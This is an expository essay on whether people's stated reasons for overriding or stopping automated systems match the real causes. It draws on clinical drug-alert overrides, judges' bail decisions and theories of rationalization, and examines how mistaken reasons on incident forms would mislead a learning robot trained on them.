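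### From average weights to a single stop

Even perfectly estimated weights describe a tendency, while an incident form is about one event. The overseer whose fitted policy appears at the start of this section gave noise by far the most weight. Suppose they stop the robot whenever the formula gives 3 or more, and write "too close to the shelf" after two different stops. Removing one cue at a time shows what caused each stop.

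| The robot when stopped | Score | Score without the noise | Score if clear of the shelf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy, near the shelf, slow | 8.0 | 2.5 | 6.0 |
| Quiet, near the shelf, fast | 3.5 | No noise to remove | 1.5 |

In the noisy case, the overseer would have stopped the robot even if it had been clear of the shelf, so the stated reason is false. In the quiet case, they would have let the robot continue if it had been clear of the shelf, so the same reason is true. Speed also caused that stop, since the score without it is 2.5. An overseer can therefore give a correct reason for a particular stop despite poor insight into their general weights, or a wrong reason despite knowing them.

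With a trustworthy model, a researcher could estimate the mismatch rate directly by repeating this calculation for every stop in a log and counting the stated reasons that fail it. Morris and colleagues did not do this, and neither did Dhami, because both asked people about their decisions as a whole.

An ordinary warehouse log would be a poor basis for such a model because noise and nearness often occur together. Recordings in which an experimenter varies the two independently would be better, but they take time to make. Morris and colleagues needed 100 choices per person to estimate nine weights reliably, and Dhami gave her magistrates only 41 cases after a pilot study suggested that people would tolerate about 40.

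## Reasons recorded when professionals override automated systems

Hospitals hold millions of records in which a professional overrode an automated system and then entered a reason. These records show that a recorded reason can be wrong or empty even when nobody has confabulated.

### Drug alerts as interventions

When a doctor or nurse orders a medicine electronically, software compares the order with the patient's other medicines, allergies and test results, and displays an alert if it finds a conflict. The clinician can cancel the order or override the alert, and many systems require a reason for overriding. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. The reasons they gave most often were that they would monitor the patient and that the patient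 had tolerated the medicine before.

Like the overseer of a learning agent, a clinician who overrides an alert rejects an automated judgement and explains why. The explanation can also change what the system does later, since hospitals may use override reasons to decide which alerts to improve or switch off. However, clinicians are defending their own orders against an alert, whereas an overseer objects to what the agent is doing.

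The main advantage of these records is that a reviewer can check them against the patient's chart, which lists medicines, doses and tests from before and after the override. The reviewer can see, for example, whether a patient had taken both medicines before, or whether the doctor ordered the promised blood test. The check is only partial, because the chart doesn't show what caused the override. Reviewers in these studies usually judge whether an override was appropriate, not what caused it.

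### What the charts confirm

Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, studied drug interaction alerts at 36 primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. To override an alert about a serious interaction, clinicians had to choose a reason from a short list. The researchers randomly selected eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often. They judged 338 of these 496 overrides appropriate, then checked the clinicians' reasons against patients' charts. The results may not apply to clinicians who override alerts less often.

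| Reason selected | Reviewers' test | Overrides that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Will monitor as recommended | The clinician ordered the relevant test within a set period, from 3 days to 12 weeks | 43 of 121 (35.5%) |
| Will adjust dose as recommended | The clinician adjusted the dose as the alert advised or, if it gave no dose, monitored the patient and made any necessary change | 21 of 35 (60%) |
| Patient has already tolerated combination | Five half-lives of the more recently started drug had passed | 63 of 78 (80.8%) |

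A half-life is the time the body takes to clear half of a drug. After about five half-lives of regular doses, the amount in the body is roughly steady, so any bad reaction has had some time to appear.

The abstract makes the third reason look less well supported than it was. It says clinicians gave this reason in 78 cases "despite no evidence to confirm this", but the results report supporting evidence in 63 of them. Some of the other 15 patients may have taken both drugs under a doctor outside the hospital network, whose records the reviewers could not see.

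The 35.5% is worrying for patient safety, but it doesn't measure how often the recorded reason was the real one. A doctor who gives the reason "will monitor" may override because they sincerely intend to order a blood test, and then forget to order it. A doctor who did order the test may have settled on the prescription before thinking about monitoring. To find out whether the intention caused the override, we would need to know whether the doctor would have cancelled the prescription if monitoring had been impossible.

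"Already tolerated" is a claim about the past, so a chart can show that it is false. However, a clinician could pick this reason without thinking and still be right. In 80 overrides, the clinician chose "other" and typed nothing, and in 47 of these (58.8%) the patient had already had prescriptions for both drugs together. Suppose that a thoughtless choice of "already tolerated" would also be right 58.8% of the time, while a considered one would always be right. If *r* is the share of thoughtless choices, then:

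1 − 0.412*r* = 0.808

The solution is *r* ≈ 0.47. This is an illustration rather than an estimate, because the two chart checks differed and the patients may have differed too. But it shows that accuracy could be 81% even if almost half of these clinicians chose the reason without thinking. Slight and colleagues suspect that some clinicians chose a reason at random to proceed.

### Blank fields and meaningless letters

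*Reasons Provided by Prescribers When Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2007) covers 291,890 overrides at six US veterans' hospitals. Clinicians who overrode a critical alert had to type a reason in their own words, but 53% of the responses contained no reason. The researchers suggest that the software accepted a press of the space bar or enter key as an answer. Two of them rated the responses and found only 20% useful to a pharmacist checking whether the order was safe, or about 43% of those that contained a reason.

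The system could also attach a reason to the wrong override. If a clinician triggered several alerts in one session, the software prompted for a single comment and stored it with all of them. A true explanation of one override could appear in the record as the reason for the others. An incident form that lets an overseer explain several stops with one sentence would create the same problem.

*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) analysed 4.2 million overrides at two hospitals in Riyadh, where clinicians overrode 95% of alerts. The most common menu choice, at 43%, was "Physician Approved Override", which only restates that the physician overrode the alert. Another 38% of entries were "No Overridden Reason Selected", so about four-fifths of the record contains no reason.

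Clinicians could also type an explanation, but they typed something in only 0.3% of overrides. Of these 13,461 entries, 68% were meaningless characters, such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

Yet when two clinical pharmacists compared 307 of the overrides with the patients' records, they judged 79% appropriate. The sample included similar numbers of common and rare alerts, so the percentage doesn't apply to all 4.2 million overrides. It does show that clinicians can record an uninformative reason for an appropriate override. Slight and colleagues found a potential reason in the patient's notes for 70 of the 80 overrides marked "other" without an explanation. The clinicians may have acted on those reasons, or the reviewers may have found justifications that the clinicians never considered.

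### Reasons that depend on the menu

*Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (Wright, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) compared the menus of override reasons at ten US healthcare organisations, which ranged from three options to 100. Across all ten, about 40% of the recorded reasons were promises to monitor the patient or take precautions, but only five organisations offered such an option. At the other five, a doctor who planned to monitor the patient had to choose something else, such as "benefit outweighs risk", or leave the reason out where the system allowed it. Two doctors who overrode an alert on the same grounds could therefore record different reasons. One organisation supplied two-thirds of the reasons, so the totals depend heavily on it.

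Many of the organisations used one list of reasons for every kind of medication alert. As a result, 84,911 overrides of drug-interaction alerts, or 4.2% of those with a reason, had a reason unrelated to drug interactions, such as "Patient is NOT pregnant". Clinicians probably did not sincerely take these to be their reasons. The true share of careless choices is probably higher, because a careless choice that happens to be relevant looks like a considered one. Wright and colleagues suspect that many users choose the first option or a random one.

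The override reasons recorded at another Saudi hospital look much more informative than those in Riyadh. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that doctors said they would monitor the patient in 33.0% of overrides, that they would adjust the dose in 27.1%, and that the patient had already tolerated the combination in 25.7%. The difference may come from the menu of reasons offered to doctors, not necessarily from greater thoughtfulness. The comparison is imperfect, because the researchers regrouped the reasons by theme and studied only drug interactions, whereas most Riyadh alerts were about duplicate drugs.

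*User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports on an alert that recommended treatment for patients with kidney disease and high blood pressure. Doctors overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts. Apart from "other", every reason on the menu was a plan: to repeat the blood pressure measurement, talk to the patient, review the chart or order a different dose. Doctors chose one of these plans in 89% of overrides. Samal and colleagues take the popular choices as a sign that doctors had understood the recommendation and had good clinical reasons to delay. That may be true, but a doctor who simply disagreed could only choose "other".

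The typed comments included reasons that the menu lacked. Some doctors wrote that the patient did not have kidney disease, or that they were not the patient's primary care doctor. The alert appeared as soon as a doctor opened the chart, and one complained, "Never met him yet. This field is too early." Another typed only "x". Doctors could also avoid giving a reason by choosing "remind me next visit", which they did for 14.6% of the alerts.

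*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, published in January 2026, covers 101,492 allergy alerts, of which clinicians overrode 98.9%. The most common reason, at 42.8%, was again a promise, "Interaction noted, will take precautions", even though the alerts were about allergies, not interactions. Clinicians overrode 98.5% of the alerts about life-threatening reactions, almost the same share as for milder ones. Many of these alerts may have been false alarms that clinicians were right to dismiss, but in those cases no precautions would have been needed.

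Reasons can be more informative when they are optional and more specific. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from "Inaccurate Warning" Overrides* (2018) examines intensive care units where clinicians could override an alert without explanation or choose from six reasons. They chose "Inaccurate warning" in only 1% of overrides. Reviewers judged 40 of 48 such overrides appropriate for allergy alerts, but none of 15 for drug interaction alerts. In those 15 cases, the clinicians may have meant that the danger was small because intensive care patients are closely observed, but the reviewers worked from the records and could not ask them.

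### Judges who override risk scores

Unlike the English magistrates in Dhami's study, bail judges in many US courts receive a computed risk score to help them decide whether to release a defendant before trial. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) find that judges often override these tools and that researchers know little about when this improves decisions. They distinguish recorded facts that the algorithm can use, such as age and criminal history, from facts that only the judge perceives, such as an expression of remorse. Judges may also respond to irrelevant influences, including their own fatigue. A judge could easily cite a defendant's remorse as a reason for an override, but would be unlikely to mention being tired.

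*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. An algorithm estimated the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again, the only risks the law allowed judges to consider. Cases were assigned to judges more or less at random, so the researchers could estimate what would have happened if each judge had released the same share of defendants but followed the algorithm's risk ranking. By this estimate, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

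In the court data, judges were 13 to 15 percentage points less likely to release defendants who were on probation or parole than other defendants with the same risk score, even though the score already accounted for that status. The less accurate judges were also less likely than the others to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, though neither was a particularly good predictor of misconduct.

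Judges also reacted to cases unrelated to the defendant in front of them. After a judge heard the case of a person arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, that judge's release rate for other defendants fell by an average of 5.4 percentage points over the next four shifts. It was back to normal by the fourth. The judge also became 5.2 percentage points more likely to override a recommendation to release. The researchers detected no change in misconduct among those released.

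The earlier case resembles a cue planted in an experiment, except that it arose in the normal course of work. Nisbett and Wilson's theory predicts that judges would rarely mention it and would instead cite something in the current defendant's file. Testing this would require the reasons judges gave for decisions made just after such a case.

Angelova and colleagues asked 28 of the judges about their reasons in general, having them rate how important 19 characteristics of defendants and cases were in deciding whether to require money bail. The more and less accurate judges reported giving similar weight to the facts used by the algorithm, and the court data also showed that they used those facts similarly. The less accurate judges reported giving more weight to demographic factors, mainly race, which matched the court data too. With so few judges, however, this difference could be due to chance.

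These answers suggest that judges have some insight into their habits, and that some will admit to an influence one might expect them to hide. They don't give a mismatch rate, because the survey covered how much weight judges generally give to different factors in money bail decisions, rather than their reasons for particular overrides. Its questions were also only about the defendant and the case, so the answers could not show whether judges knew that an earlier case had affected them.

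### Four explanations of a poor record

Haste, self-protection, menu design and confabulation can all make the recorded reason differ from the actual cause of the override. They can occur together, as when a hurried doctor picks the safest-looking option from a poor menu. Each explanation predicts a different result if an experimenter changes how people give their reasons.

| Explanation | Change to make for a random half of clinicians | Result that would support it |
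|---|---|---|
| Haste | Shuffle the order of the options | Whichever option comes first becomes more popular |
| Self-protection | Keep the reasons confidential | Clinicians admit to more embarrassing reasons |
| Menu design | Add options or allow free text | The reasons change but the decisions do not |
| Confabulation | Remove the fact that clinicians usually cite | They make the same decisions and give another reason |

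Haste is plausible wherever alerts are frequent. In the Riyadh hospitals, every 100 inpatient medication orders produced 323 alerts. But a high override rate does not prove haste. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, a review from October 2026, points out that an override may reflect a duplicate message or a justified clinical decision, and recommends tracking response times and later safety alongside the stated reasons. A reason selected within a second of the alert appearing is unlikely to reflect much thought, even if the decision was correct.

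Clinicians may choose override reasons that protect them, because those reasons can become evidence. Wright and colleagues note that a reason written at the time may be useful if a patient comes to harm or alleges malpractice. A clinician who chooses "Will monitor" because it would look better in court than "I get too many of these alerts" is not confabulating.

Fear of blame can also affect the decision itself. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, but returned to normal shortly afterwards. In Kentucky, the economist Albright found that recommending leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases, perhaps because a judge who follows a recommendation risks less blame if the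 defendant reoffends. Neither result shows whether judges recognised this influence.

The evidence for menu design is the strongest, since Wright and colleagues documented how much the options vary and Samal and colleagues recorded reasons that their menu lacked. But a better menu would not solve the whole problem. The clinicians in Slight and colleagues' study all used the same system, yet the charts confirmed the stated reason or action for 83% of the nurses' appropriate overrides and only 47% of the staff physicians'. The two groups may have differed in workload or the kinds of patients they treated.

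Confabulation is the hardest of the four to establish, because it depends on what the person believes. A researcher could start by giving doctors simulated orders with no time limit, letting them explain their decisions in their own words, and keeping their answers confidential. For a random half of the doctors, the chart would show that the patient had already tolerated both drugs. If these doctors cited that history but overrode the alert no more often than the others, the history probably made little difference to most of their decisions. The researcher would then have to ask whether the doctors believed it had made a difference, because a doctor may cite a patient's history merely to justify a decision.

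## Why people rationalize and what their reasons are still worth

A clinician who overrides a drug alert and cites the patient's history may be accurately reporting what caused the decision. The clinician may instead be stating a standard, that such a history justifies overriding such an alert, whatever prompted this decision. Or the clinician may not know what prompted it and be making a sensible guess.

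A clinician's stated reason for overriding an alert, such as the patient's history, can be read as a report, a standard or a guess, and the facts that would count against it depend on the reading. As a report, it is false if the clinician would have overridden the alert without that history. As a standard, it can still hold in that case, but it fails if the history is a poor ground for an override or if the clinician wouldn't apply it to the next patient. A guess makes the same claim as a report, with weaker evidence. Theories of why people rationalize give grounds for preferring one reading to another.

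### Judgement before reasons

Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, argues that moral reasoning seldom causes moral judgement. The judgement usually comes first, as an automatic intuition, and people construct the reasoning afterwards. Fine's *Is the Emotional Dog Wagging Its Rational Tail, or Chasing It?* summarises Haidt's view that private reasoning, when it happens at all, is biased and serves to justify the judgement. Haidt does allow that one person's arguments can sway another and that people occasionally reason their way to a judgement.

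An overseer with half a second to stop a robot has little time to reason, so on Haidt's account a designer shouldn't assume that the stated reason describes reasoning done before the stop. But a reason composed afterwards can still be true. Suppose an overseer once worked out that robots near shelves are dangerous and has since stopped dozens of them. The next stop may be automatic, and the overseer may think of the words "too close to the shelf" only when filling in a form about it. If the overseer would have let the robot continue had it been clear of the shelf, the stated reason is correct about what caused the stop.

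Moral reasons sometimes pass that test too. In a commentary published with Cushman's *Rationalization is rational* (2020), Dahl and Waltzer describe interviews in which 81% of adolescents and adults said it would be wrong to push one person to his death to save five. Nearly half of them explained that the victim was not involved in the situation. In a second study, the person to be pushed had tried to kill the other five, and only 27% thought pushing him was wrong. So changing the fact people had cited changed the judgement. But the new story also made the victim guilty of attempted murder, so it changed more than his involvement.

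### Reasons meant for other people

Mercier and Sperber (2011), in *Why do humans reason?*, propose that people reason mainly to persuade others and to evaluate others' arguments. They cite evidence that reasoning often distorts beliefs and leads to poor decisions, which would be odd if its function were to improve them. If they are right, a speaker needs a reason that listeners will accept, even if it isn't the one that moved the speaker. The reason an overseer gives on an incident form would then reflect a standard the overseer expects colleagues to share.

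Evans (2011) grants in *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing* that reasoning may have evolved for argument, but holds that it also came to support reflective thinking and consequential decisions. An overseer who spends a minute deciding whether to take a robot out of service may well act on the reasons they later write down.

Having to give a reason can also change the decision. Altay and Mercier, in another commentary on Cushman, cite an experiment in which people had to justify a choice between products. This made people in Hong Kong more likely to pick a compromise option and people in the United States less likely to, in line with what each culture values. Similarly, an overseer who expects to have to write down a reason for stopping a robot might let it continue because "it sounded odd" seems too weak a reason to write down, and a log of reasons would not show that this had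 happened.

Altay and Mercier use the social account to explain why people go on to act on reasons they invented. Someone who gives a reason conveys that they share the listener's values, acted on them, and will keep doing so. Breaking this implied promise later damages their reputation. A reason that misstates why someone acted can therefore still be a fair guide to what they will do next. Tierney and Uhlmann describe an experiment that fits this account. The race of the victims in a moral dilemma influenced which general principle people endorsed, and people then applied the same principle to a second dilemma with victims of a different race.

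A stated reason commits an overseer only to the extent that someone is likely to notice a breach. An overseer whose supervisor discusses the incident forms has a motive to stop the next robot that passes equally close to a shelf, but one whose forms go unread has made no commitment to anyone. People may break even an explicit promise. In Slight and colleagues' study, clinicians who gave "will monitor as recommended" as their reason ordered the test in only about a third of cases.

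### Self-knowledge as interpretation

Carruthers (2011), in *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive*, proposes that a single mental faculty, which he calls mindreading, supplies all our knowledge of beliefs, desires and similar attitudes, both our own and other people's. This faculty works by interpreting evidence. In his view, people are directly aware only of sensory experience, such as sights, sounds and mental images. He rejects philosophers' traditional assumption that people know their own thoughts in a way that nobody else can.

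Levy gives an example of the kind of evidence Carruthers relies on. Experimenters pay some people to write an essay against their own opinion, and ask others, in a way that is hard to refuse, to write one without pay. The unpaid writers later report opinions closer to those in the essay, while the paid writers do not. A natural explanation is that the paid writers think they wrote the essay for the money, while the unpaid writers infer that they must have believed some of it.

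On this theory, an overseer's reason is a guess. They may be directly aware of hearing a whine and seeing a narrow gap, but they have to infer why they reached for the button. Their guess can still be better than a stranger's because they have more evidence to interpret, such as a flash of alarm or a half-formed sentence about the motor. That could be why people choosing homes in Morris and colleagues' study described their own decisions better than observers did. This account also implies that an overseer has no such advantage when the decisive cue left no impression they can recall.

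### How an invented reason could be useful

People often come to believe the reasons they invent. They even rate a lottery ticket as more likely to win once they have bought it, which looks like an error. Cushman argues that people evolved to rationalize because it helps them on average.

He begins by claiming that conscious planning is only one influence on behaviour. A planner combines beliefs about what will happen with desires about outcomes to pick the best act. Instincts, habits and social norms influence acts without this calculation. But natural selection shaped the instincts, reward and punishment shaped the habits, and cultural evolution shaped the norms, so the acts they produce tend to be useful. These influences therefore carry information that the planner may lack. That information is in the wrong format for a planner, because an instinct or habit amounts to "do this", while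 a planner needs to know what is true and what is worth wanting.

In Cushman's view, rationalization translates between the two. A person sees what they have done, works out which beliefs and desires would have made it sensible, and adopts them. His example is a taboo in Fiji against eating certain seafood, most species of which are toxic, while pregnant or nursing. A woman who avoids these foods only because others do might explain her behaviour by concluding that they are dangerous. That belief did not cause her to avoid them, but it is true, and it lets her draw conclusions the taboo doesn't cover, such as that she shouldn't feed these foods to the sick. Cushman calls the invented reason a useful fiction. Dahl and Waltzer point out that most of the women in the original study already believed the foods were risky, so the example illustrates the idea without supporting it.

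Habits are a harder case, because the experiences that trained a habit should also have informed the person's beliefs. Cushman answers that people forget those experiences, or never paid attention to the relevant detail, while the habit remains. An overseer who has heard several motors get noisy shortly before they failed could have learned to stop noisy robots without ever believing that the noise precedes a failure.

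Since many beliefs could make an act look sensible, the person also needs a way to choose among them. Cushman describes the choice as an approximation of Bayesian inference. If *a* is the act, *b* the beliefs and *d* the desires, then:

P(*d*, *b* | *a*) ∝ P(*a* | *d*, *b*) × P(*d*, *b*)

An explanation is probable if it would have led to the act and was plausible beforehand. Someone who recoils from a snake concludes that snakes bite, not that they shoot crossbows, because only the first belief was plausible beforehand. Computer scientists use the same logic in inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers the rewards that would explain observed behaviour.

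The formula also shows how the information in a habit can get lost. Suppose the warehouse overseer stops the robot out of habit because of the noise, but barely notices it. They then consider three beliefs that might explain the stop. The starting figures are invented.

| Belief | Probability before the stop | Chance of stopping, given the belief | Probability after the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gap was unsafe | 30% | 80% | 81% |
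| The motor was failing | 5% | 90% | 15% |
| Nothing was wrong | 65% | 2% | 4% |

The overseer concludes that the gap was unsafe. If they had heard the noise clearly and started with 50% for the motor, 15% for the gap and 35% for nothing, the same calculation would have given the motor 78%. Both inferences are reasonable, but in the first case the overseer adopts a belief about the shelf, and the habit's information about motors never reaches their conscious reasoning. On this reading, the stated reason starts as the overseer's guess about themselves and becomes a standard once they adopt it.

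### Objections and Cushman's reply

Weinberg and Weinberg object that habits are trustworthy only where feedback corrects them, as it does in driving to work but not in saving for retirement. Overseers get little such feedback when they stop a robot, because stopping it prevents any accident that would have shown the stop was necessary. They may get better feedback from the robots they fail to stop. Weinberg and Weinberg add that people rationalizing their behaviour look only for rational explanations, so they miss influences such as the order in which they saw things.

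Ellis and Schwitzgebel think Cushman neglects how rationalization harms discussion. They imagine a customer who receives $20 in change instead of $1 and keeps it, telling herself that the cashier is a fool who once sold her a damp newspaper. Refuting these reasons achieves nothing, because she will find others. The same pattern would be informative in a warehouse. If engineers convince an overseer that the gap is safe, but the overseer keeps stopping the robot and gives a new reason each time, the gap was probably not the cause.

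Another danger is that the invented belief grows stronger. Stanford, Thomas and Sarnecka consider a dog owner who avoids a river path out of habit and explains this as fear. The habit persists alongside the new fear, so the owner always avoids the path more than the fear alone would explain, and each new explanation increases the fear. D'Cruz argues more generally that false beliefs distort the picture of the world people use to plan. Tierney and Uhlmann cite evidence that people who rationalize their hiring decisions discriminate more by gender while considering themselves more objective.

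Some critics doubt that rationalization has much effect. Stafford examines one of Cushman's main examples, in which experimenters tricked people into thinking they had chosen one holiday destination over another. The participants' ratings moved by about 0.07 on a six-point scale. Pärnamets, Johansson and Hall, who run choice-swap experiments, report that some people accept a swap, defend it and later repeat their original choice. Others accept it and sincerely say they have no idea why they chose as they did. The researchers ask whether these people are irrational for giving no reason, if rationalization is rational.

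In his reply, Cushman separates self-serving rationalization, which makes a person look good, from self-benefitting rationalization, which improves their later reasoning. He accepts that the self-serving kind exists and usually makes reasoning worse, and he leaves open whether both come from one mechanism. He attributes the small effects to the experiments, in which the researchers assigned the holiday destinations at random. The supposed choice therefore contained no information, and a sensible person would infer little from it. This defence is fair, but it also means such experiments can't show that self-benefitting rationalization occurs.

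De Neys provides better evidence from studies of puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. Some people give the right answer immediately but can't justify it until they think longer. The justification they then find is sound, although it didn't produce the answer. However, most interventions lack the provably correct answer that these puzzles have.

Cushman also concedes that instincts, habits and norms may be out of date in a world that changes quickly. He expects people to discount reactions that are obviously mistaken. For example, someone who jumps away from a rubber snake need not conclude that rubber snakes are dangerous. But people can only do this if they know what set off the reaction, so an overseer who reacted to a noise but blames the shelf won't find out whether the noise was a false alarm.

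### What confabulation costs and brings the person

In *Stranger than Fiction*, Bortolotti focuses on how confabulation benefits the person who does it, rather than on information hidden in the act. She argues that confabulation is harmful in that it produces an ill-grounded explanation, which often leads to further ill-grounded beliefs. But people who confabulate lack the information that would correct them, so they usually can't offer a better explanation or recognise that they need one. An ill-grounded explanation can then be better than none, because it helps people see themselves as competent and largely coherent agents.

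Overseers may need some of that confidence to intervene at all. But the benefit goes to the overseer, while the further false beliefs can spread to everyone who reads the form. Unlike Bortolotti's individual, an organisation can also keep recordings and inspect motors to get the missing information without relying on the overseer's memory.

### When the standard is enough

How much a false report matters depends on whether the real cause was a sign of danger. Suppose again that the overseer stopped the agent because of the noise but sincerely wrote "too close to the shelf" as the reason.

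| | The gap really was too small | The gap was safe |
|---|---|---|
| **The noise was harmless** | The standard is a better guide than the cause | Neither is worth following |
| **The noise came from a failing motor** | The standard is sound, but the fault remains | The robot avoids safe gaps, and the fault remains |

Suppose an overseer stops a robot because a loose panel is rattling, but says the robot was passing too close to the shelves, which it was. The stated reason didn't cause the stop, but it is still a good standard for the robot's behavior, because keeping further from shelves will make the robot safer and learning to avoid rattles will not. The same applies if the overseer stopped the robot because they were tired or had just watched another robot swerve. In these cases, a designer who wants the robot to do what overseers approve of on reflection should prefer the stated reason,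 though predicting the next stop still requires knowing the actual cause.

If a worn bearing made the noise, the overseer was responding out of habit to a problem that nobody had put into words. Cushman hopes rationalization will recover this kind of information, but here it hides it. The company widens the gap around its shelves and considers the incident closed, and the motor later seizes in an open aisle under a full load.

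The two errors also differ in how easy they are to discover. Engineers can test whether a gap is safe without knowing why the overseer pressed the button, so they can discover that a standard is bad. But they are unlikely to inspect a motor that isn't mentioned on any form.

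## What an agent learns when the stated reason is wrong

Engineers who read a false reason on an incident form may inspect the wrong part of the robot. A learning agent can repeat this mistake on a larger scale, because designers can train it on thousands of forms that nobody checks. What it learns depends on which reasons overseers give by mistake and how the training method uses them.

### A hundred stops

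Suppose overseers stop the warehouse robot 100 times. Motor noise causes 60 of the stops, and closeness to a shelf causes 40. Let *C* be the cause of a stop and *R* the reason the overseer writes down. An error table gives the probability of each reason for each cause, and the share of forms that name a reason is the sum over all causes:

P(*R*) = Σ P(*R* | *C*) × P(*C*)

Nisbett and Wilson's theory predicts that errors will favour visible, plausible cues. Suppose that overseers always recognise a shelf stop but blame the shelf for half of the noise stops. For comparison, suppose they make random errors, naming the wrong cause 30% of the time whatever the real cause was. These rates are invented, but both error patterns give the same mismatch rate of 30 wrong reasons in 100.

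| Cause | Stops | Biased errors: wrote "shelf" | Biased errors: wrote "noise" | Random errors: wrote "shelf" | Random errors: wrote "noise" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 60 | 30 | 30 | 18 | 42 |
| Shelf | 40 | 40 | 0 | 28 | 12 |
| Total | 100 | 70 | 30 | 46 | 54 |

Engineers who read the biased forms would conclude that shelves are the main problem. If they trained the robot to keep clear of shelves, they would expect 70 fewer stops but get only 40 fewer, because overseers would still stop a noisy robot in the middle of an aisle. If the errors were random, noise would still be the most common reason on the forms, so the engineers would start with the motor.

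The true reduction could exceed 40 if the two cues are connected. If the motor strains mostly in narrow aisles, a robot that avoids shelves will also avoid those aisles and run more quietly. The engineers would then see a larger reduction than one would expect from the causes alone, and they might take it as proof that the forms were right.

False reasons can also distort the rule the agent learns. Suppose overseers stop a quiet robot only when it comes within 40 centimetres of a shelf. When the robot is noisy, they stop it as far as 80 centimetres away because of the noise, but say it was too close to the shelf. An agent that avoids every distance they called "too close" will stay 80 centimetres away, and may refuse to enter aisles it could safely use.

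### Why more forms do not help

Collecting more forms reduces chance variation but not bias. With 100 biased forms, the share naming the shelf will usually fall within nine percentage points of 70%, and with 10,000 forms, within one point. Neither range includes the true share of 40%, so a larger log makes the engineers more certain of the wrong figure.

Random errors don't disappear with more data either, but they do less harm. If overseers name the wrong one of two causes with probability *e*, then:

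recorded share = *e* + (1 − 2*e*) × true share

Noise causes 60% of the stops, but with *e* at 0.3 it is the stated reason on only 54% of the forms, however many the company collects. As long as *e* is below 0.5, the more common cause is still the more commonly stated reason. Wu's randomly reversed choices similarly shrank the differences between answers more than they changed the order.

Biased errors can reverse the order at a much lower mismatch rate. If overseers attribute more than ten of the 60 noise stops to the shelf, noise is no longer the most common reason on the forms, so a mismatch rate just above 10% is enough. A cue that caused no stops could become the most common reason if overseers who don't know why they acted usually name it. A designer who knows only the mismatch rate therefore can't tell how misleading the reasons are.

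### What an audit can recover

Engineers can correct the totals if they know the error table. To estimate it, they could show overseers recordings of the robot passing a shelf at a distance the overseers normally accept, with motor noise added to a random half. If overseers almost never stop the quiet robot but usually stop the noisy one, noise caused nearly all the stops in the noisy half. The engineers can then count how many of those stops the overseers blame on the shelf. The recordings have to show the shelf, because otherwise overseers would have no chance to blame it and would seem more accurate than they are.

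Let *a* be the share of noise stops that overseers blame on the shelf, and *b* the share of shelf stops that they blame on noise, which a similar audit can estimate. With two causes:

true noise stops = (forms naming noise − *b* × all forms) / (1 − *a* − *b*)

For the biased forms, this gives (30 − 0) / 0.5 = 60. For the random errors, it gives (54 − 30) / 0.4 = 60. The formula fails if *a* and *b* add up to 1, because overseers then give each reason at the same rate whatever the actual cause, and the forms contain no information about it.

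The audit also has to be large. Suppose the engineers audit 20 noise stops and find that overseers blamed the shelf for ten. The 95% confidence interval for *a* runs from about 27% to 73%, so the corrected number of noise stops could be from 41 to all 100. If they audit 200 noise stops and find the same proportion, the range narrows to 53–70.

Even a perfect error table doesn't show what caused each stop. Of the 70 forms that name the shelf, 40 are right and 30 are wrong, so each has a 57% chance of being right. A designer could correct the totals by training the agent to treat every such stop as 57% shelf and 43% motor noise. But an engineer would have to listen to the recordings to find the 30 that contain a straining motor.

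The table also goes out of date as the agent learns. Once the robot keeps clear of shelves, overseers can no longer blame a shelf for the stops that noise still causes. They may start to name the noise or choose another visible cue, such as speed. An audit also misses any cause that nobody thought to include.

### Marking what matters in an image

The harm a false reason does depends partly on how the training method treats the cues the person didn't name. Some methods add weight to the named cue, while others teach the agent to ignore everything else.

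An early method lets people mark features that should not matter. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, add a penalty to the usual training objective of an image or text classifier:

penalty = λ × Σ (*A* × *g*)²

Here *g* is how strongly the model's output responds to a small change in a feature, *A* is 1 for features marked irrelevant and 0 for the rest, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The test used images of handwritten digits with a grey patch added. The shade of the patch indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network scored 99.6% in training and 55% on the test, compared with 96% on a test without patches. Marking the patches as irrelevant overcame the problem.

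Ross and colleagues made the penalty soft because people's marks may be imprecise. But a soft penalty still pushes the agent in the wrong direction when the mark is wrong. Suppose the warehouse robot has a microphone, and an engineer reads the forms and marks sound as irrelevant. Training would then teach the robot to ignore the cue that caused most of the stops.

*Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Guan, Verma and colleagues, 2020) applies marked images to reinforcement learning. A trainer rates the agent's action as good or bad and draws boxes around the objects that mattered. A program then blurs everything outside the boxes in several ways, and the agent learns to give each action the same value in the blurred images as in the original. In two of five games, the agent needed about 35% less experience and feedback to learn a nearly optimal strategy. In another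 game, adding the boxes was no better than using good-or-bad ratings alone.

Most of these tests used a computer program as the trainer, with hand-coded rules that boxed the right objects. Guan and colleagues also ran a small test with human trainers on a driving game, and the boxes again improved results. In half an hour, the trainers averaged 2,026 ratings with boxes and 2,405 without, so marking objects took little extra time. The experiment did not test whether the trainers boxed what had influenced their ratings.

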